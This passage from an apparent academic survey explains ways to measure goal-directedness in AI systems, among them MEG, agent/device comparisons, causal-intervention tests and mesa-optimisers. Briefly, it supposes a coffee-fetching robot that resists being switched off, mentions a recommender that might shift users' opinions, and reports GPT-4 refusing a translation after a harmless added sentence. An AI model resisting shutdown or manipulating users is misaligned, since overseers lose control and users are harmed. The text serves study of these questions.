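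There may also be more than one person to assist. Suppose the operator wants every parcel left at the desk, but the customer waiting for this one has asked for it at the loading bay. Even if the robot asks them both and gets clear, truthful answers, it won't know where to go until someone decides whose instruction counts.

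## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

Whichever goal we judge a system by, we can also ask how far that goal, or any goal, organises its behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance suggests testing whether assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal. Dennett left the comparison informal, but several researchers have since turned it into a calculation that scores a record of behaviour or a policy.

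### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two ways to describe a system. A device description gives the output that follows each input. An agent description gives the quantity that the system maximises, from which the observer works out the outputs. Every system can be described both ways, so the useful comparison is how well each description predicts. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A purely reactive system can also count as an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. The network's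 weights make a very long device description, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

To do the calculation, an observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, and gives each entry a prior weight. For a record of inputs x and outputs y, M_d is the probability of the outputs averaged over the devices, and M_g is the same average over the agents. If the observer starts at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

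P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

The averaging guards against overfitting. A long list probably contains an entry that fits the record perfectly, but that entry has little weight because the list is long.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chose its moves using only the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. Each agent wanted one of the four balloons and took a best move towards it, apart from errors at some unknown rate. The table gives −ln of the probability that each description assigned to several paths, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

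| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1.

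The verdicts match most people's intuitions, but they depend on which agents are on the list. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. The device description did better (64.49 against 92.14) until Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally change goals, which brought the agents' figure down to 30.30. The wall-follower could also be described as having a goal, that of avoiding walls, but the only goals on the list were balloons. Orseau and colleagues think it stops looking like an agent once we notice the simple rule "turn when there is a wall in front". They may be right, but their experiment did not test that rule against the goal of avoiding walls.

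The result is also a probability that one description is better, not a degree of goal-directedness. The agent description has a probability that rounds to 1.00 for both the direct path and the 66-step detour, although the direct path is much more efficient. The device description has a probability of 0.92 for the random path, although both descriptions predict that path badly.

In their most general version, the lists contain every computable device or goal, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. A device can then be a program that works out what some agent would do, so an agent description can beat the best device description by at most a fixed margin, the length of that extra program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they use. The opposite risk is then that everything looks like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the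 time they spend planning, so they propose lowering the agents' weights to compensate. They accept that two observers with different weights can reach different verdicts on the same behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimises that function.

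In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph. S is the side the cheese is on, D is the mouse's move and T is whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from S to D, because the mouse can react to what it sees, and from both S and D to T.
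2. Pick a candidate decision and a candidate utility. Here the decision is D, and the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. Work out how an agent with that utility would behave at every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible.
4. Find the policy from step 3 that best predicts the real behaviour, and subtract what a random guess would have scored.

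The third step gives the measure its name, since entropy is a measure of randomness. A model with any further pattern in it would assume something beyond the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and has a certain degree of success. For a single decision, the policies all have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent comes to choose the best option almost always. If β is negative, the agent favours worse options.

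The score is then

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy, and the maximum is over the policies π* from step 3. The sum is over all the decisions D, |D| is the number of options at each, and Pa_D is the set of variables with arrows into D, which hold the information the decision can depend on. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

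Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best predictor from step 3 does the same, which requires

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

and so β = ln 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor is always right and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

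MacDermott and colleagues give the first policy's expected utility as 0.8, but that is its probability of success. With payoffs of +1 and −1, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This error does not affect the score.

MEG measures how much better we can predict a mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese, not how often it gets the cheese. A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum, because someone who makes that assumption will still predict one move in five wrongly.

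### What the mouse can perceive

The arrows into D show what the mouse can react to, and the score can depend heavily on them. MacDermott and colleagues do not work through the following case, but their formula determines the score. Suppose the mouse always follows a scent, and the scent comes from the side with the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer films the mouse and sees it reach the cheese in four trials out of five.

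The mouse's score depends on what the observer's graph shows it sensing, even when its movements are the same. If the graph shows the mouse seeing the cheese, the mouse appears to ignore what it sees in one trial out of five, and it scores 0.19. If the graph shows the mouse smelling only the scent, following the scent is its only optimal policy, so the mouse is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69.

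The first graph represents the mouse as knowing the facts, while the second represents it as having only its evidence. A low score may therefore mean that the observer assumed the system had information it lacked. If the scent were right only 60 per cent of the time, the first graph would give a score of 0.02 and the second 0.69, and an observer who wrongly used the first would conclude that the mouse hardly cared about cheese.

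*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a wider form of this worry. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, so capability confounds any measure based on behaviour. A causal graph can account for poor senses, as in the scent example, but it is harder to draw one for an agent that has all the information and cannot plan more than three moves ahead.

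### What the score can be

MacDermott and colleagues prove three results about MEG.

The score does not change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any nonzero number. This is desirable because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves the ranking of gambles the same. Simpler methods lack this property. If we fixed β at 1 and put the utilities into the formula for π_β, the average log probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13. Doubling all the utilities would change it to −0.018, even though the mouse's behavior is the same. MEG avoids this because it searches over all values of β, and halving β cancels the doubling.

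The score cannot fall below 0, because the predictors always include the completely random policy, which gains nothing over a random guess. Its maximum is the sum of ln |D| over all the decisions, which it reaches when the system's policy is uniquely the best (or uniquely the worst) for the utility function. This maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 for twenty choices among four. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy pursues the goal instead of acting randomly, and a longer task can provide more evidence. So a score of 10 on a long task does not show that a system is more goal-directed than the mouse, which scored 0.69.

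Finally, a system scores 0 for any utility that its decisions cannot influence. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to act completely at random, which predicts the system's behavior no better than guessing. For example, a mouse that always runs left when it rains scores 0 for the goal of rain, because where it runs doesn't affect the weather.

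### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal but cannot say which. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they take a class of utility functions and use the highest score that any of them achieves. The class can contain every utility function of some chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

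The score depends on which variables the observer chooses as the target. If the system's own actions are among them, Shah's construction applies, and any policy without randomness gets the maximum score. So it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target. A system may also get a low score despite strongly pursuing something nobody thought to include. They conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness in the variables the observer chose.

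MEG also cannot reliably separate final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the system's score for tomorrow's outcome is at least as high as its score for next week's. The proof gives each of tomorrow's outcomes a utility equal to the average utility of what will follow from it, so any policy has the same expected utility under both measures. This is useful for safety testing because we can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But it also means that when a courier drives to a petrol station, her driving may be as good evidence that she wants petrol for its own sake as that she wants it to make her deliveries.

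### Tests in a windy grid

For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues find the best β gradually, raising it when the real policy achieves more utility than the model does and lowering it when the real policy achieves less. When they do not know the goal, they use a neural network as the utility function and adjust its weights along with β. The method needs access to the environment, because a record of past behaviour does not show how much utility other policies would have achieved.

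They tried it in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must walk from one top corner to the other without stepping off a cliff along the top edge. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and any other square −1. Wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it 30% of the time.

The first experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. For the real goal, the policy scored 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.20 at an error rate of 0.5. When the method selected the utility function, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. In both cases the score fell as the behaviour became more random, as it should.

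The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 needs explaining, especially since an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. The kind of error probably explains it. The policies from step 3 make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas the tested policy was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG therefore gives a low score to a system that nearly always does the right thing but whose rare mistakes are as likely when the stakes are high as when they are low. A machine with an occasional hardware fault might be such a system.

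The second experiment kept the policies optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, but rose slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. The scores with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36. This is because the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the real one did.

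For the one-square goal, the method with a free choice of utility found 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the real goal. A perfect search would have found at least 37.8, provided the network could represent the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may get stuck and so gives only a lower bound. They also expect the calculation to become infeasible in large environments.

### The lamp and the desk again

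MEG depends on the conditions under which we observe a system. Suppose the parcel robot chooses between two corridors, with the desk and the green lamp always down the same one, and always picks that corridor. It scores 0.69 both for reaching the desk and for reaching the lamp. Now suppose we place the lamp and the desk independently at random, and the robot always follows the lamp. It still scores 0.69 for the lamp, but it reaches the desk only half the time, so its score for the desk falls to 0.

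The first pair of scores is correct, because both goals did predict the robot's behaviour in those conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change with the conditions. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, as we did by moving the lamp, but leave this to future work.

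### Counting the reward functions that fit

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a definition that researchers could compute for larger systems. Theirs does not ask how well a particular goal predicts a policy. It asks how much more likely the policy is to turn up when we draw a goal at random and solve for it than when we draw a policy at random. They use three ways of drawing a policy:

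- Uniform policy sampling picks the actions at random.
- Uniform reward sampling gives random rewards throughout the environment, then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly so for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but puts rewards in only a few places and almost nothing elsewhere.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio, for instance

G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | policy sampling)

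Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability c that a policy came from reward sampling, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into

G(π) = c / (1 − c)

A policy with c = 0.8 has a goal-directedness of 4. A policy with c = 0.5, to which the classifier assigns equal probability of belonging to either class, has a goal-directedness of 1.

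The definition uses sparse rewards because they are simpler to state, which discourages contrived reward functions, and because an agent usually has to plan further ahead to reach them. Xu and Rivera can therefore compare sparsity sampling with either of the other two methods.

Xu and Rivera first tested the idea in randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. Simple classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones to some extent. The best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more. The next best was how many other states it could reach from those it visited. But the classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards everywhere. In less structured environments, they drew 10,000 reward functions, and even the most common optimal policy turned up only one to three times. Optimal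 policies were then spread almost as evenly as random ones, so there was little difference for the ratio to measure.

The second test used Taxi, a simple game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on rewards everywhere, and a neural network learned to distinguish the two groups. To check what it had learned, they took policies trained on the game's ordinary reward and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the cab got stuck in loops. The network's ratings hardly changed. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against their classifiers, because a measure of goal-directedness should rate a policy lower when its cab gets stuck. They suspect that the network had mainly learned how often a policy stays put, and call these tests inconclusive.

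Finally, they fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and another from its error on a single random token in each text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could then rank models fine-tuned on a different set of problems by how sparsely they had been trained. It rated the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

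This is evidence that the density of the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. All the models were learning to predict the same kind of text, and there is no independent reason to think that a model corrected on one token pursues a goal any more than a model corrected on all of them does. Xu and Rivera also tested only one base model, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up quirks of their fine-tuning.

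The definition itself is also a problem, because it gives a low score to a policy that is optimal for only a few reward functions, however single-mindedly the policy pursues them. Suppose a robot crosses the whole warehouse to reach one remote corner. Few random reward functions make that trip worthwhile, since most put something nearly as good closer by. Yet the trip looks more purposeful than stopping at the nearest convenient spot. MEG would give the robot a high score for the goal of reaching the corner, but only if someone tested for that goal.

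### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that MEG does not distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They give three variations on the mouse example.

In the first, there is no cheese in the grid. Every policy does equally well at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching, and MEG gives every policy 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available, so strictly speaking, all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is harmless if we read MEG as evidence, because behaviour in an empty grid gives no evidence about whether the agent is trying to get cheese.

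A harder case is a mouse that always runs to the smell of an empty cheese wrapper. Most people would say that it wants cheese and has a false belief, but it scores 0 because MEG uses the real effects of its actions, not the effects it expects. Adding trials can fix this. If half of the trials have cheese at the source of the smell, and the mouse cannot tell which half, then following the smell is its best policy overall and it scores 0.69. But the observer has to guess which trials to add, which requires already having some idea of what the mouse believes.

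In the second variation, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its "random" and "optimal" behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already deal with this case, and it does. If the stone has only one option, the upper limit on its score is ln 1 = 0. If we pretend that it chooses between left and right, the choice has no effect and the score is again 0.

The third variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the no-influence result covers this case, since we could draw the graph with an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate. The formal statement of the result does rule out such a causal path, but the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. That is true here, so the mouse scores 0 for ending up in the hole. They are right that the answer changes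 with the description. If the mouse always falls in from the right and we make the side of entry the target, it scores 0.69. That seems the correct result for a different goal, since a mouse could care about which side it enters from without caring about the hole.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a measure designed to separate goals from abilities. The measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), compares an agent's performance with the best it could have achieved by fully using its measured capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance and a negative score means worse than random. An agent that builds a poor tower because it measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best. Rajcic and Søgaard think that this measure could handle the stone and the black hole, but it gives neither a score. The best a stone can do is also what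 it would do at random, so 0 and 1 fall at the same point on the scale and the calculation would divide by zero. It is probably better to leave goal-directedness undefined for a stone than to give it a 1, though MEG's score of 0 is more convenient.

### The mouse that runs away

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs to it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and defend it because MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. A mouse that avoids the cheese in every trial is surely reacting to it.

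That is a fair defence of the number, but not of the phrase "goal-directed towards getting cheese", which nobody would apply to this mouse. A developer who read only the score also could not tell an assistant that reliably helps from one that reliably does harm. MacDermott and colleagues suggest correcting this by making the score negative if the policy earns less utility than random behaviour would. The fleeing mouse then scores −0.69, and a mouse that goes to the cheese only one time in five scores −0.19.

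When the utility function is unknown, the correction matters less, because the candidates will normally include "avoid the cheese" as well as "get the cheese", and the fleeing mouse scores +0.69 for avoiding it. The observer then has to check which utility function scored highest, as well as the score itself.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation puts two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide at the same time. The causal graph has an arrow from each mouse's decision to the other's, which makes a loop, and MEG requires a graph without loops. Game theory has methods for such situations, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate and what they know about each other. For example, if one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.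 The calculations also grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Part of the difficulty comes from the description of the case. A mouse cannot see the other's decision and make its own at the same moment. If we draw separate variables for each moment, each mouse reacts to what the other did just before, and the loop disappears. To score one mouse, we can then treat the other's policy as a fixed part of its surroundings, like the wind in CliffWorld. A step away from the cheese may earn a high score against a rival that falls for the bluff and follows, and a low score against one that does not.

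The price is that the score holds only for that rival. If both mice are learning, it goes out of date as soon as either of them changes. This is a real restriction for AI agents that work with people and with each other, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that nobody has shown how to compute such scores at that scale. They have no objection to the measures as practical tools, so long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where these hold. (Their broader claim, that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, belongs to the section on whether goal-directedness depends on the observer.)

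### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse is supposed to want. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese at some point, or only something to stop its hunger. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the mouse's behaviour will often fit the longer description just as well.

This happened in CliffWorld, where a goal that covered only the nearest squares predicted the agents' behavior better than their real goal did. An observer who did not know how the experimenters had made the policies would have chosen the narrower goal. Both goals scored high, so MEG can show that some goal predicts a system well without determining which of several similar goals the system has.

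Further trials can narrow the choice. If we block the nearest squares and the agent goes to the others, the wider goal is the better description. Similarly, if a mouse ignores a new piece of cheese, it did not want just any cheese. An observer can run only a limited number of trials, but for safety it is enough to distinguish goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour where the system will be used. For example, if the only cheese in a house is cheddar, it makes no difference there whether the mouse wants cheddar or cheese in general.

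## Goal-directedness as a cause inside the agent

A high MEG score shows that a goal predicts what a system does, but not that the goal helps produce the behaviour. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit. An observer can't tell which as long as the lever keeps delivering food. Several accounts of goal-directedness therefore also require that the system act as it does because of what the action brings about. Researchers can test this by changing the outcome, or the link between the action and the outcome, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

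### Making the food worthless

The classic test in animal psychology is outcome devaluation, best known from experiments on rats by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. It has three steps:

1. Train a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, give the rat pellets followed by an injection that makes it ill, until it no longer wants them.
3. Return the rat to the lever, deliver no pellets, and count how often it presses.

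The lever must deliver no pellets in the third step, because otherwise the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Rats with moderate training do press less. After very long training, they often keep pressing almost as much as before, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit.

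Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A model-based agent uses a world model to predict what each action will lead to, while a model-free agent stores only how much reward each action has brought in each situation. Suppose pressing brings a pellet nine times in ten and a pellet is worth 10, so both agents value pressing at 9. If the pellet's value then falls to −5, the model-based agent calculates 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 and stops at once. The model-free agent still has 9 stored and keeps pressing until enough bad pellets have lowered it.

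The test is stricter than everyday judgement. Rajcic and Søgaard cite an argument by Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson that only controlled laboratory tests can establish intentions in animals, so walking up to food does not show that an animal intends to get it. Devaluation is also hard to apply to a trained network, since nobody knows in advance what would make an outcome less attractive to it. It is often easier to keep the outcome the same and change what the actions do.

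### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. This definition is narrower than the usual one in AI, and close to what others mean by a goal-directed system. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

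Kenton and colleagues think this improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions, which is based only on what a system actually does. That comparison may count the rock as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal. It also gives little evidence of agency when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the plain description of that choice is already as short as possible.

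Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If someone usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that wanted it and knew of the change would choose left. It would also choose left if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way. If both things changed, it would go back to choosing right.

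The test turns such experiments into a causal graph:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify its mechanism, meaning the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If its decision rule changes, draw an arrow from that mechanism to the rule.
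3. Cut the links between variables and see which arrows survive. If position no longer affected the chance of cheese, the mouse would stop reacting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop reacting to anything, so it must have been reacting because of what its choices bring about.

The third step separates final from instrumental goals, which MEG cannot do reliably. But the result depends on which variables the observer includes in the graph. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the same procedure labels the mouse's position as its final goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to this choice.

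A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the heater stays on. The rewiring changes one mechanism, the heater's effect on the room, but the thermostat's rule does not change in response. No arrow therefore leads from that mechanism to the rule, and the thermostat is not an agent. If we include the thermostat's designers, the system counts as an agent, because had they known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was hot.

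The same reasoning usually applies to a trained policy. Suppose we swap left and right in the parcel robot's steering. If its policy is frozen after training, the robot gives the same commands as before and drives into a wall. If we train it again with the swapped steering, it learns to give the opposite commands. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process and the policy together are an agent, while the policy alone generally is not. They infer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

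That seems right for the thermostat, but frozen policies differ a great deal. Suppose the robot's training had included some runs with swapped steering, and it had learned to check which way it turns. With its steering swapped, it would start off in the wrong direction, correct itself and reach its destination. Its weights would not change, because one fixed policy covers both cases, yet the robot seems to adapt to what its actions do. So researchers have to run the test on each trained policy, using changes that the system can detect.

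The test can also reveal influence that designers overlooked. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no reason to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from records of past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, those records would differ, which would change the predictions and, in turn, the recommender's policy. The policy therefore still depends on how content changes opinions, which the researchers wanted to prevent.

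Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph, but only if every agent responds optimally to every change. A mouse that wants cheese but is slow to learn could fail the test. They also assume that separate agents have separate goals. In an assistance game, where a human and a robot share a payoff, the procedure wrongly treats the two as a single agent.

### Would it still fetch the key?

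Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a room behind a locked door, and it gives up 1 of that reward to fetch the key from down the corridor. It seems to fetch the key in order to open the door. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define this kind of intention precisely. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

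Fetching the key yields 10 − 1 = 9, whereas going straight to the locked door yields nothing. Suppose also that a floorboard near the hook creaks whenever the agent passes.

| What we guarantee | Going straight to the door yields | At least as good as 9? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has the key | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The floorboard creaks | 0 | No | No |

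The agent intends to have the key and to open the door, because it would not make the trip if it could get either result without going. The creak is a side effect, even if the agent knew that it would happen. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee also gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends all of these because each is a necessary step, so the definition covers instrumental goals.

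The full definition has two refinements. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, where no one of these would be enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative as good, so that the charity's newsletter does not slip in. They also let an agent intend an outcome only in the circumstances where its action makes a difference. With π for the agent's policy, π′ for an alternative and Y for the set of outcomes, the central condition is

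E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

All these expected utilities are calculated from the agent's own picture of the world, so the definition is relative to the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical case in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

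We usually can't inspect an agent's internal model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

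To test whether the key is a means of getting through the door, we open the door where the agent can see it. If the agent now goes straight through, the key was a means. If it still goes to the hook, it may want the key for its own sake, it may be following a fixed routine like the dung beetle with its missing ball, or it may not have registered that the door is open. If we hand it the key before it sets out and it still visits the hook, it is probably following a routine.

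Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. When other researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained this way, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

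They also applied the behavioural definition to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another exchange, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", so making the user say that word was an instrumental goal.

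A third exchange shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence, which named the explosive in English, made GPT-4 treat the request as dangerous. The sentence was supposed to guarantee one outcome, that the user knew how to make the explosive, without changing anything else, but adding it to a language model's prompt also changes the prompt in other ways. An observer can partly control for this by adding sentences that mention the same subject without guaranteeing the outcome.

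### Searching for a plan

These tests infer a cause from how the system's behaviour changes, without examining its internal workings. Other accounts require a particular kind of process inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The person who designed it was an optimiser, because they searched through possible designs for one that worked.

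Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of a network's weights for those that score well. The network it produces may or may not be one, and most image classifiers are not. But training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and uses its own objective to choose one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is whatever an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this is another example of Shah's contrived utility function and is uninformative.

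If the system does search, its objective explains its behaviour in new situations, because it computes each new action from that objective. A planner whose model includes the open door will skip the trip to the hook without any retraining. But search may not be essential. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, AlphaGo's purely reactive network has no objective unless some search is hidden in it, even though an opponent could hardly tell it from a system that searches. Their ultimate concern is whether a system has a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

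Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, draws a related distinction, but argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He argues that systems that also use a model of their environment for forward search, working out what would follow from each action before choosing, can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The rat experiment suggests why forward search matters. If an agent presses the lever because its model predicts a pellet and it values pellets, then the prediction and the value together resemble a reason, and removing either stops the action. Butlin's standard is less demanding than Dung's version of acting for reasons, which requires an agent to reflect on its reasons.

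Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that agents can have intent without planning. They compare a model-free agent, which looks up an action for each situation, with the fast, automatic human thinking often called System 1. Most everyday human behaviour is automatic in this way, and we still call much of it intentional. A driver, for example, changes gear on purpose without deliberating. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems, so their argument depends mainly on the point that habits can be intentional. Their motive is also practical, because the law defines some wrongs, such as deception, partly by intent. If algorithms could never have intent, nobody could enforce those laws against the use of an algorithm.

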